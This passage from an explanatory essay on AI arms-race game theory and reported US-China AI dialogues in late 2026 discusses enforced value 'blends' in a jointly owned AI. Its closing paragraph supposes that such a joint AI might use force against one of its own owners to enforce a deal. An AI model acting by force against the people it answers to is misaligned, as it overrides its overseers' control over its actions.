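
Even an enforced blend covers only what the decisive AI will do with the future. Abraham and colleagues list other prizes for being first, including access to new markets, influence over technical standards, leverage over other countries and military advantage. A company may also want fame, or its founders may want to be the people who did it. If being first is worth an extra 0.1 for its own sake, a gap of 0.1 between winning and losing remains under an enforced blend.

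Profit may be the hardest of these motives to remove, because countries earn it before the race ends. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues divide the race into rounds. In each round there is some chance that a country develops AGI, and if neither does, both collect a return on their progress so far. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 0.05 in every round before it does. On average there will be nine such rounds, so the country earns an extra 0.45. If accelerating lowers its payoff by 0.15 when AGI arrives, as before, the country will accelerate even though an enforced blend has made the final prize the same for both.

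Countries may hold back for longer if they can respond to each other's choices. They could agree to go slowly, with each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other speeds up. Abraham and colleagues show that this can work when AGI is likely to be many rounds away and both countries do better if they both hold back than if they both accelerate. Each must be able to detect when the other speeds up, and the threat deters less when AGI seems close.

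Security is harder to separate from values. A state might trust the joint AI completely and still fear what its rival could do with ordinary AI in the meantime, such as attacking its power grid or weakening its nuclear deterrent. A blend that takes effect in three years offers no protection until then, so the state would want arms control as well.

A race can also continue after the original reason for it has gone. Emery and colleagues refer to Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

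Some commercial pressures could reduce the incentive to race even without a deal. Abraham and colleagues point out that a country in second place might benefit from copying the leader's work, which could make being first less valuable or even a disadvantage.

### What have the United States and China discussed?

China and the United States, the two governments that could most plausibly negotiate a blend, held several rounds of talks about AI in late 2026. The first took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

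The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers, while the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it wasn't clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs.

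Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out what the dialogue would cover. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) mentions the incident channel and shared methods for testing models. The plan included no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

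In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

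The race continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent argued American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

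None of these published accounts mentions what an AI should value or how much weight it should give each country's interests. The talks could still prepare for such a bargain. They could build trust, which Armstrong and colleagues list as a way to reduce enmity, and shared testing methods would help two owners check a joint AI. However, the rule on military decisions could conflict with a self-enforcing blend. Bessent said that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, but a joint AI might have to use force against one of its owners to stop that owner from breaking the deal.
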